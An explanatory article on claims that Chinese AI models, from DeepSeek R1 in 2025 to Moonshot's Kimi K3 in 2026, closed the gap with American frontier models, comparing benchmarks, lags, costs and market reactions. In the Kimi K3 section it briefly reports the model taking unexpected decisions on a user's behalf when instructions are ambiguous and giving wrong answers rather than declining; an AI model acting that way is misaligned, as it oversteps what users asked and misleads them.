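# Claims after DeepSeek that China had closed the gap in frontier AI

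## What was claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American models on several tests. Commentators soon wrote that China had caught up with the United States in advanced AI. Politicians, investors, journalists and researchers have since made the same claim after many other Chinese releases. Their critics usually accept that the Chinese models are good but dispute how far they remain behind the best American ones.

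The disagreement was clearest after 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead*, announced that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". That spring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. Strictly, both could be right, because CAISI had tested an older and weaker model than Kimi K3 and estimated the lag in time, while Axios relied mainly on Kimi K3's rankings that week.

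### Models, benchmarks and weights

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. A higher count does not by itself make a model more capable. When People's Daily praises the later Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open-source model, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), it is describing the model's size rather than its capability.

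People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers usually publish their own scores on launch day and choose which tests to show, which can affect which model appears to lead. For example, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, scored 75.7 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, against 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 against Opus's 59.6, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba published 16 such comparisons, and Qwen4-Max came first in four of them, according to a summary on the PyTorch Korea forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

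A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and R1 is also one. Reasoning models sped up progress in the field. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

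Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A closed model is available only through its developer's or a partner's service. Chinese companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", but People's Daily explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. DeepSeek, for instance, releases its weights but not its training data. Downloads can come with conditions. Businesses that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to Kimi K3 must reach an agreement with Moonshot, which can take up to 30% of the revenue.

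Chinese developers publish their models' weights far more often than the leading American developers, but not always. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its August 2026 flagship, and then withheld those of Qwen4-Max.

The frontier means the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Some of those models are not publicly available, because their developers are still testing them or have given only a few customers access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Outsiders can therefore usually compare only the most capable models that have been publicly released.

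### The companies

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. All three keep their best models closed.

The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, is one of Moonshot's investors and also competes with it through its own Qwen team. Z.ai, which many reports still call Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a research division called Seed and is best known abroad for its video generator, Seedance. Tencent, Baidu and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own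 models.

Gul argues from this crowd that perhaps no Chinese company will ever beat the top American laboratories on every measure, and that different companies will instead outdo them in different fields, as ByteDance has in video. That may well describe how the industries will compete, but the claims since DeepSeek have mostly been about general-purpose language models, and a country can have one of the best video generators in the world while still being months behind in those.

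### Lag and score gap

Two common measures of how far apart the countries are can give very different impressions of the same models. The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test at the same date. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. Suppose an American model scores 60 out of 100 on a test in January, a newer American model scores 66 in August, and a Chinese model scores 60 in September. The score gap in September is then 6 points, and the lag is eight months, because an American model had already scored 60 in January.

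On an easier test, the same three models might score 95, 97 and 95. The score gap shrinks to 2 points, although the models have not changed and the lag is still eight months. A small score gap is therefore a poor measure of the lag unless one also knows how fast scores on that test have been rising.

Lags are also hard to measure, because the result depends on which American model they are counted from. If the Chinese model had scored 62 on the harder test, it would have beaten the January model and fallen short of the August one. Its lag would be eight months counted from the January model, but one month counted from August, when an American model first reached 62 or more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 says this happens because developers release models every few weeks or months, so capability appears to rise in steps and two models rarely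 get exactly the same score.

In the spring of 2026, Stanford University's AI Index said that the performance gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). It was reporting a gap in scores, with Anthropic's best model ahead by just 2.7%. CAISI estimated a time lag of eight months that same season.

### Four meanings of "closed the gap"

People who say that China has closed the gap may be making any of four claims, and they easily switch between them. Axios claimed parity in an article's title, then wrote that Kimi K3 had caught up to models that led the field "just weeks ago", which would be a short lag.

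**Parity.** Taken literally, "closed the gap" means that a Chinese model equals the best American one. An independent tester could confirm this by finding that a Chinese model matches the best released models on many kinds of task, including held-out benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret so that developers cannot train on them. A win on one test is not enough, and the claim is false if the best Chinese model keeps losing on most tests.

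When Epoch AI compared the two countries on its index, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's Seed, said on 3 December 2026 that ByteDance still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a fairly clear margin, as 邓 and 张 (2026) reported in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. His remark did not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek. In *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), published before Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, the Chinese technology site 快科技 also expected that model to fall short of the American flagships.

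**A lead in open-weight models.** This claim excludes closed models. It could mean that the most capable open-weight model is Chinese, or that developers around the world download and build on Chinese models more than any others. The most capable model may not be the most widely used, since a slightly weaker one may be cheaper to run or have a less restrictive licence. A stronger American open-weight model would refute the claim about capability, and download counts could refute the claim about use.

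Neither sense implies parity, because China can lead in open weights and trail overall. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It also reported that Kimi K3 came third in an independent ranking, behind two closed American models.

**A lag too short to matter.** Whether a lag matters depends on its length, which can be measured, and on what the model is for. Axios made a mainly commercial case that a business might happily take a model near the frontier if it cost 40% less and could run on the business's own computers. Such a buyer may not mind a lag of seven months, the average Epoch AI found, with a range of four to 14. But every month may matter to a government that hopes to find and fix flaws in its software before a rival has equally capable tools.

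The claim can be tested only if it states a purpose and the longest lag, in months, that would still count as closing the gap. Several Chinese releases in a row with lags below that limit would support the claim, while a short lag followed by a long one would count against it.

The claim that China would soon take the lead is a forecast about the speed of progress. The evidence favours it only if the lag shrinks from one release to the next, calculated the same way each time. A lag that stays at seven months gives no reason to expect China to overtake the United States, because both countries are then advancing at the same rate. A growing lag would be evidence against the claim.

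The forecast would come true if a Chinese model surpassed every American model and stayed ahead for longer than the few weeks until the next American launch. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has tracked a similar milestone on Arena (formerly LMArena), a site that ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. As of July 2026, Chinese models had reached Arena's top five, but none had taken first place and held it.

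### The main releases, 2025–2026

The table pairs the main Chinese releases with the strongest American models on general release at the time. Rankings sometimes differ on which American model was strongest, and from July 2026 the table lists the American models that reports of the period used for comparison.

| Date | Chinese release | Leading American model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (OpenAI) |
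| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | o3-pro (OpenAI) |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Early November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, preview | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
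| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
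| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |

The autumn releases were mostly upgrades or lighter models. 快科技 put GLM-5.4 at a little over 700 billion parameters and described it as a stopgap before GLM-5.5, which was to have more than 3 trillion. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Citing unnamed insiders, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that the company was by then aiming for the end of the year, and that new American restrictions could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027 if the company lost all access to computing power abroad.

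## DeepSeek R1 and the claim of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model and the first Chinese model in the table above, on 20 January 2025. The company published the model's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Within a week, a prominent investor had compared R1 to Sputnik, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost more market value in a day than any company before it.

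### R1's results and training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, reports R1's scores on 20 benchmarks. For ten of them, it also reports the score of o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time.

| Benchmark | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | 65.9 | 63.4 |
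| Codeforces (rating) | Competition programming | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reasoning about long texts | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Each model came first on five tests. R1 led by at most 2.5 points, while o1 led by 8.4 points at editing code and 16.9 at recalling obscure facts. The claim that R1 matched o1 was fair for mathematics and competition programming, but not for everything.

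DeepSeek chose these tests itself. It also copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so nobody had run the two models side by side. Arena's voters did compare them directly, and on 24 January R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model, after the site had adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator and was not much better than its predecessor at software engineering.

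That predecessor was V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024. DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The training used questions that a program could mark, such as mathematics problems with a single correct answer. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the program rewarded the correct ones. DeepSeek then scored each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 were right, each right answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model learned most from rare successes.

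DeepSeek did not give the model examples of good reasoning at this stage, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its own work. DeepSeek named this model R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed most of these problems in R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 readable examples.

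### The $5.6 million figure

Many news stories put the cost of R1 at under $6 million. The number came from DeepSeek's earlier paper on V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where the company counted GPU hours. One GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The main training run took 2,664,000 of them. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that its chips, Nvidia H800s, would cost $2 an hour to rent:

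2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000

In a later revision of the R1 paper, DeepSeek put R1's own training at an additional 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Chip time for the two models together cost about $5.9 million.

The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from V3's size that the training should have needed about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. That was still very few for a model of V3's quality. Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of this elevenfold difference comes from the models' designs. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, while Llama uses all 405 billion, about eleven times as many.

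The figure of $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate for one training run, but DeepSeek had to spend far more than that to make the run possible. The company wrote that the figure excludes its earlier research and its experiments on designs and data. Any failed runs would also be excluded. The calculation covers only chip time at an assumed rent, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, argued that a $6 million run could produce a model like R1 only if the laboratory had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research. McKenna (2025) quoted him as one of several sceptics in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*.

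Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the most detailed reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the week after R1's release. He cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced chips, which he valued at around $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about $40 million to buy. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies.

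The billions that American companies were spending paid for research, staff, data centres and many different models, some of which were never released, so it was a mistake to compare them with DeepSeek's $6 million. A fair comparison would be between one training run and another. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If the figure was $30 million, V3 cost a bit less than a fifth as much.

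Amodei argued that even this saving was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models of a year before, which he counted as another factor of two. Together, these factors implied that V3 should cost an eighth as much to train as those models, and he thought the real saving was probably smaller. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because the fourfold rate was his guess and he did not give Sonnet's exact cost. But even rough figures are enough to show that the ratios in the headlines were wrong.

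### From the App Store to "Sputnik"

DeepSeek offered R1 in a free app that showed the model's reasoning, while o1 showed users only the final answer. By Monday 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's US App Store. That day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost just under 17% of its market value, or $593 billion, a Wall Street record for one company in one day, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and an index of chipmakers fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020.

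Investors worried mainly that Nvidia might sell fewer chips if companies could train good models cheaply with few of them. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling", since he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that Nvidia called R1 an "excellent AI advancement". The share prices are poor evidence of how far ahead American models were, because investors could have sold Nvidia for the same reason if an American start-up had published V3 and R1.

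President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American technology companies and welcomed cheaper ways of building AI (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). The phrase that lasted came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had written on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 shocked Americans who had assumed their country was ahead.

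Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, rejected the comparison with Sputnik and thought it revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. The comparison is also historically flawed, because the Soviet Union reached orbit before the United States, whereas DeepSeek had matched, on some tests, a kind of model that OpenAI had already released.

### Who said China had caught up, and who denied it

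Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to American AI companies, made one of the plainest claims of parity. On 23 January he said that DeepSeek's model was the best or "roughly on par with the best American models", according to Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025). He was describing results on Humanity's Last Exam, a new test of very hard academic questions that his company had helped to create. In the interview, transcribed by GoTranscript, he explained that no model scored above 10% on it. A good result was impressive, but it came from a single academic test.

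Others agreed with him. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had once put the country two or three years behind, said in an interview that China "has caught up in the last six months" (quoted in GoTranscript's *China's AI Leap*). Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that R1 performed on par with o1, and V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at a small fraction of the price.

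In *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, published in Fortune, Hetzner (2025) wrote that R1 suggested China had caught up with the United States and might be "on the cusp of eclipsing" it. R1's scores did not support the claim that China might be about to move ahead, since one release cannot show that a lag is shrinking.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a more careful claim. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, he wrote that China "is catching up", citing two years of progress by several Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, rather than R1 alone. He also compared the $60 OpenAI charged for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of o1's output with the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1's.

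Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said at Davos in the week of R1's release that the United States was "probably a year-plus ahead in models" (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs*, 2025). Unless she was counting unreleased models, her estimate is hard to reconcile with R1's results in mathematics, because OpenAI had released the full version of o1 less than two months before.

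Amodei's estimate was shorter: he judged that DeepSeek had produced a model "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He was comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and counting from when the companies had trained them. Sonnet was released in June 2024 and V3 in December, six months apart. He also wrote that Sonnet remained better at many things, especially practical programming. DeepSeek's own results at least partly support him on programming. An updated version of Sonnet solved 50.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3 and 49.2% for R1. In mathematics, however, V3 was well ahead, scoring 39.2 on AIME 2024 to Sonnet's 16.0.

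Amodei largely agreed with the enthusiasts about R1 itself, writing that it "essentially replicates" o1, with similar results. The two sides were often talking about different models. Comparing R1 with o1 showed a lag of weeks, but Amodei compared the underlying model, V3, with its American equivalent and saw a lag of most of a year. He also had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay argued for stricter export controls on chips.

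### The next three months

Newer models soon provided a test of the claim of parity. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, and three stronger models followed by mid-April. The table gives each developer's published scores for a single attempt at each problem.

| Model | Release | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 49.2 |
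| o3-mini, high effort (OpenAI) | 31 January 2025 | 87.3 | 79.7 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 63.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 91.6 | 83.3 | 69.1 |

o3-mini was a small, cheap model, and it beat R1 clearly in mathematics and science while equalling it at repairing software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was worse than R1 at competition mathematics but 13 points better on SWE-bench Verified. Developers run that benchmark with different supporting software, so a difference of two or three points means little, but 13 is hard to explain that way. By late March, Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of R1 on all three tests, and in April o3 extended the lead in software repair to about 20 points.

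So R1 may have equalled the best released American model, but only on some kinds of task and for less than two weeks. OpenAI had also announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, so the frontier was already ahead of the released models.

### Why R1 looked closer than it was

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives ten reasons why R1 drew so much attention, a list he first drew up in June 2025. He estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American models at the time, although it had matched some of their important features sooner.

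Several of his reasons concern timing. R1 appeared just before a run of American releases, when DeepSeek compared most favorably with its rivals. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was also so new that a little of it brought large gains, and DeepSeek's shortage of chips hardly mattered yet. DeepSeek also looked further along than it was because it released R1 as soon as the model was usable, with little apparent safety testing and with faults that it fixed only in a May update.

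The app was another reason. It was free, well designed and fun to use, and it let people watch a model reason, which they had rarely been able to do before. Users tried it on the things it did best and overlooked the features it lacked. It takes a while to find out how good a model is, and until then the novelty of R1's style made it seem better than it was.

Zvi also blames the $6 million figure. He writes that comparing it with an American company's budget is like saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food. He thinks investors knew too little about AI to judge the news and forgot that running R1 would require chips, quite possibly Nvidia's.

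His remaining reasons are about what people wanted to believe. Chinese models had been much further behind, so many people assumed that a country catching up this quickly would soon take the lead. China's admirers liked the story, and so did American hawks, who saw a Chinese threat as a reason to act. Advocates of open models, some of them close to the Trump administration, saw R1 as proof that closed models were doomed.

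The points about timing are the most convincing, because the releases and scores of the following weeks support them. It is much harder to show how much people's wishes shaped the reaction. Someone who badly wants China to have caught up can still be right that it has, and Wang and Schmidt were at least pointing to a model whose good results were genuine.

### The case for R1

The best argument for the claim is that DeepSeek quickly reproduced a new way of training models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without publishing the method behind it. Four months later DeepSeek had a comparable model and had explained in detail how to build one. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, which would make the achievement less independent. Even so, a country that can reproduce a major advance within four months is a much closer competitor than one that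 needs two years.

R1-Zero was arguably the more important result, because it suggested that a strong base model could learn to reason without people first showing it how. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, called it "significantly more important than R1". Dario Amodei's essay on DeepSeek and export controls does not discuss R1-Zero. He admired V3's engineering but thought R1 "much less interesting". In the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader quoted ARC Prize's assessment and asked whether Amodei had deliberately played R1-Zero down.

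V3's engineering is also evidence that Chinese companies could do more than copy. Aravind Srinivas, the founder of the AI search company Perplexity, told CNBC that "it's not like China is a copycat" and that DeepSeek had halved its computing needs by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, without losing accuracy.

Amodei replied that R1 had arrived at an unusual moment, when companies were spending so little on reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He said any company with a good base model could afford that. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 for R1, which is within that range. Other Chinese companies also built reasoning models. Alibaba had released a preview of one in November 2024, and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1.

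These releases support both sides. They show that DeepSeek's success was not a fluke and that several Chinese companies could follow a new method within months. They also suggest that the method was briefly cheap and fairly easy to follow. Amodei predicted that this would change once companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning, because chips would then matter much more. DeepSeek's next reasoning model, the May update of R1, came out six weeks after o3.

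## How the claim returned with later models, up to Kimi K3

After R1, people announced that China had caught up whenever a strong Chinese model came out. Zvi lists the ten releases between R1 and Kimi K3 that came closest to another "DeepSeek moment". Eight were models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and one was Manus, an AI agent that briefly drew a lot of attention in 2025. The remaining one was OpenAI's GPT-5, an American model that made China look closer because it disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025.

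He says these episodes follow a pattern. A Chinese model comes out, somebody cites an impressive benchmark, and commentators conclude that America's lead is gone. The correction comes later, when testers try the model on other tasks or an American company releases a better one.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in early November 2025. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) relied on a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests and combines the results into an index. K2 Thinking scored 67, just behind GPT-5. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months earlier, so even a tie would have meant a lag. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, less than two weeks after K2 Thinking, and took the lead.

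Stanford's AI Index had already described the gap as effectively closed, using scores from March 2026, before DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April. DeepSeek advertised big improvements in knowledge, reasoning and long multi-step tasks, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. CAISI later corrected the claim of parity, estimating the gap at eight months.

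The claim became more precise after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, calculated that the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk to a record low of 6%, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that the figure fell after GLM-5.2 reached first place in a ranking of agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. Two Chinese models had also entered the global ranking of LiveBench, another set of tests.

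The size of the gap depended heavily on the choice of tests. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 51 for GLM-5.2 and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a gap of 15%. NDTV reported that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore brought real progress but did not close the gap.

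### What Moonshot published about Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai. People could use it that day through Moonshot's own service, and the company released the weights on 27 July, as promised.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2. It uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Moonshot estimated that its new design and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing into capability. Zvi suspects that size explains much of the improvement and that K3 is roughly what one would expect of a Kimi model this large.

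The company published results on 35 benchmarks in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The table gives ten of them.

| Benchmark | Area | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Coding | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Coding | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE Marathon | Coding | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
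| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Professional work | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |
| APEX-Agents | Professional work | 37.6 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 81.6 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 78.9 |

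scaling01 counted that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks but Fable 5 on only 12. Against GPT-5.6 Sol it won slightly more than half. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 just seven weeks before K3, so this was a strong set of results. K3's worst deficit was on Humanity's Last Exam, where it trailed Fable 5 by almost 10 points and also lost to Opus.

Some features of the tests probably made K3 look better than it was. Moonshot ran it at maximum effort, which let it write very long reasoning. The models also used different supporting software, and Moonshot took many of the rivals' scores from results published by others. When Fable 5 refused a request under Anthropic's usage policy, Opus 4.8 could answer in its place, so some of Fable's scores partly measure a weaker model.

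The choice of subjects may also have helped. scaling01 noticed that the list had no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and no serious mathematics. In Epoch AI's first tests on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Moonshot itself did not claim parity. Near the top of the announcement, it wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under limitations, it admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two models. It also warned that K3 could make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions were ambiguous.

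Some of the coverage claimed more than the announcement did. In the Fortune article *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Gordon (2026) wrote that Moonshot claimed K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had used those words about a single experiment, in which the models had up to 24 hours to speed up small programs that run on AI chips. Gordon applied them to the whole model. He later called K3 "Mythos-level", after the more powerful Anthropic model on which Fable 5 is based.

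### First on Arena, third on Artificial Analysis

The most widely quoted result was K3's first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website or app. Arena's voters gave K3 an initial rating of 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th, and no Chinese model had led the ranking before. K3 also came first in six of the ranking's seven categories.

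Artificial Analysis (2026) tested a wider range of abilities and put K3 third with 57 points, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and just ahead of Opus 4.8 (56). K3 came first in a test of automating office software. It was second to Fable 5 at preparing reports and other documents from large collections of files, but on that test it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

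K3's factual knowledge was less reliable. It answered 46% of Artificial Analysis's factual questions correctly, up from 33% for the previous version, K2.6. But when it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39% for K2.6.

These results support a claim that K3 was among the three or four best released models that week and the best at building web pages, but not that it equalled Fable 5, which led the broader index and won most of Moonshot's own comparisons.

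### Price and the stock market

K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* noted that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for K2.6. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 and Fable 5 cost $50 for the same amount.

Prices per token exaggerate the saving when the cheaper model uses more tokens to finish a task. Artificial Analysis also measured the average cost per task on its index. K3 cost $0.94, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Opus 4.8 $1.80. K3's output tokens were half the price of Sol's, but a finished task was only about 10% cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04.

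Less than two days after K3 launched, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it was running out of computing capacity, so many people could not try the model. Most of the first opinions therefore came from people who had only read the scores and perhaps seen a few demonstrations.

Share prices fell on Friday 17 July, and reporters compared the drop with the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025. The Nasdaq lost 1.4% and an index of chipmakers lost 1.6%, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026). On the day of the DeepSeek sell-off, they had lost 3.1% and 9.2%.

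K3 was only one of several causes. Choe (2026), in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, reported for the Associated Press that chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought prices were too high and doubted that demand would last. The war with Iran was also pushing up oil prices, and several companies had published disappointing results. Alphabet's shares had fallen by 4% on the day of K3's release. Zvi took this as a possible sign of another panic, but KRDO attributed the fall to reports that Google was delaying a flagship model.

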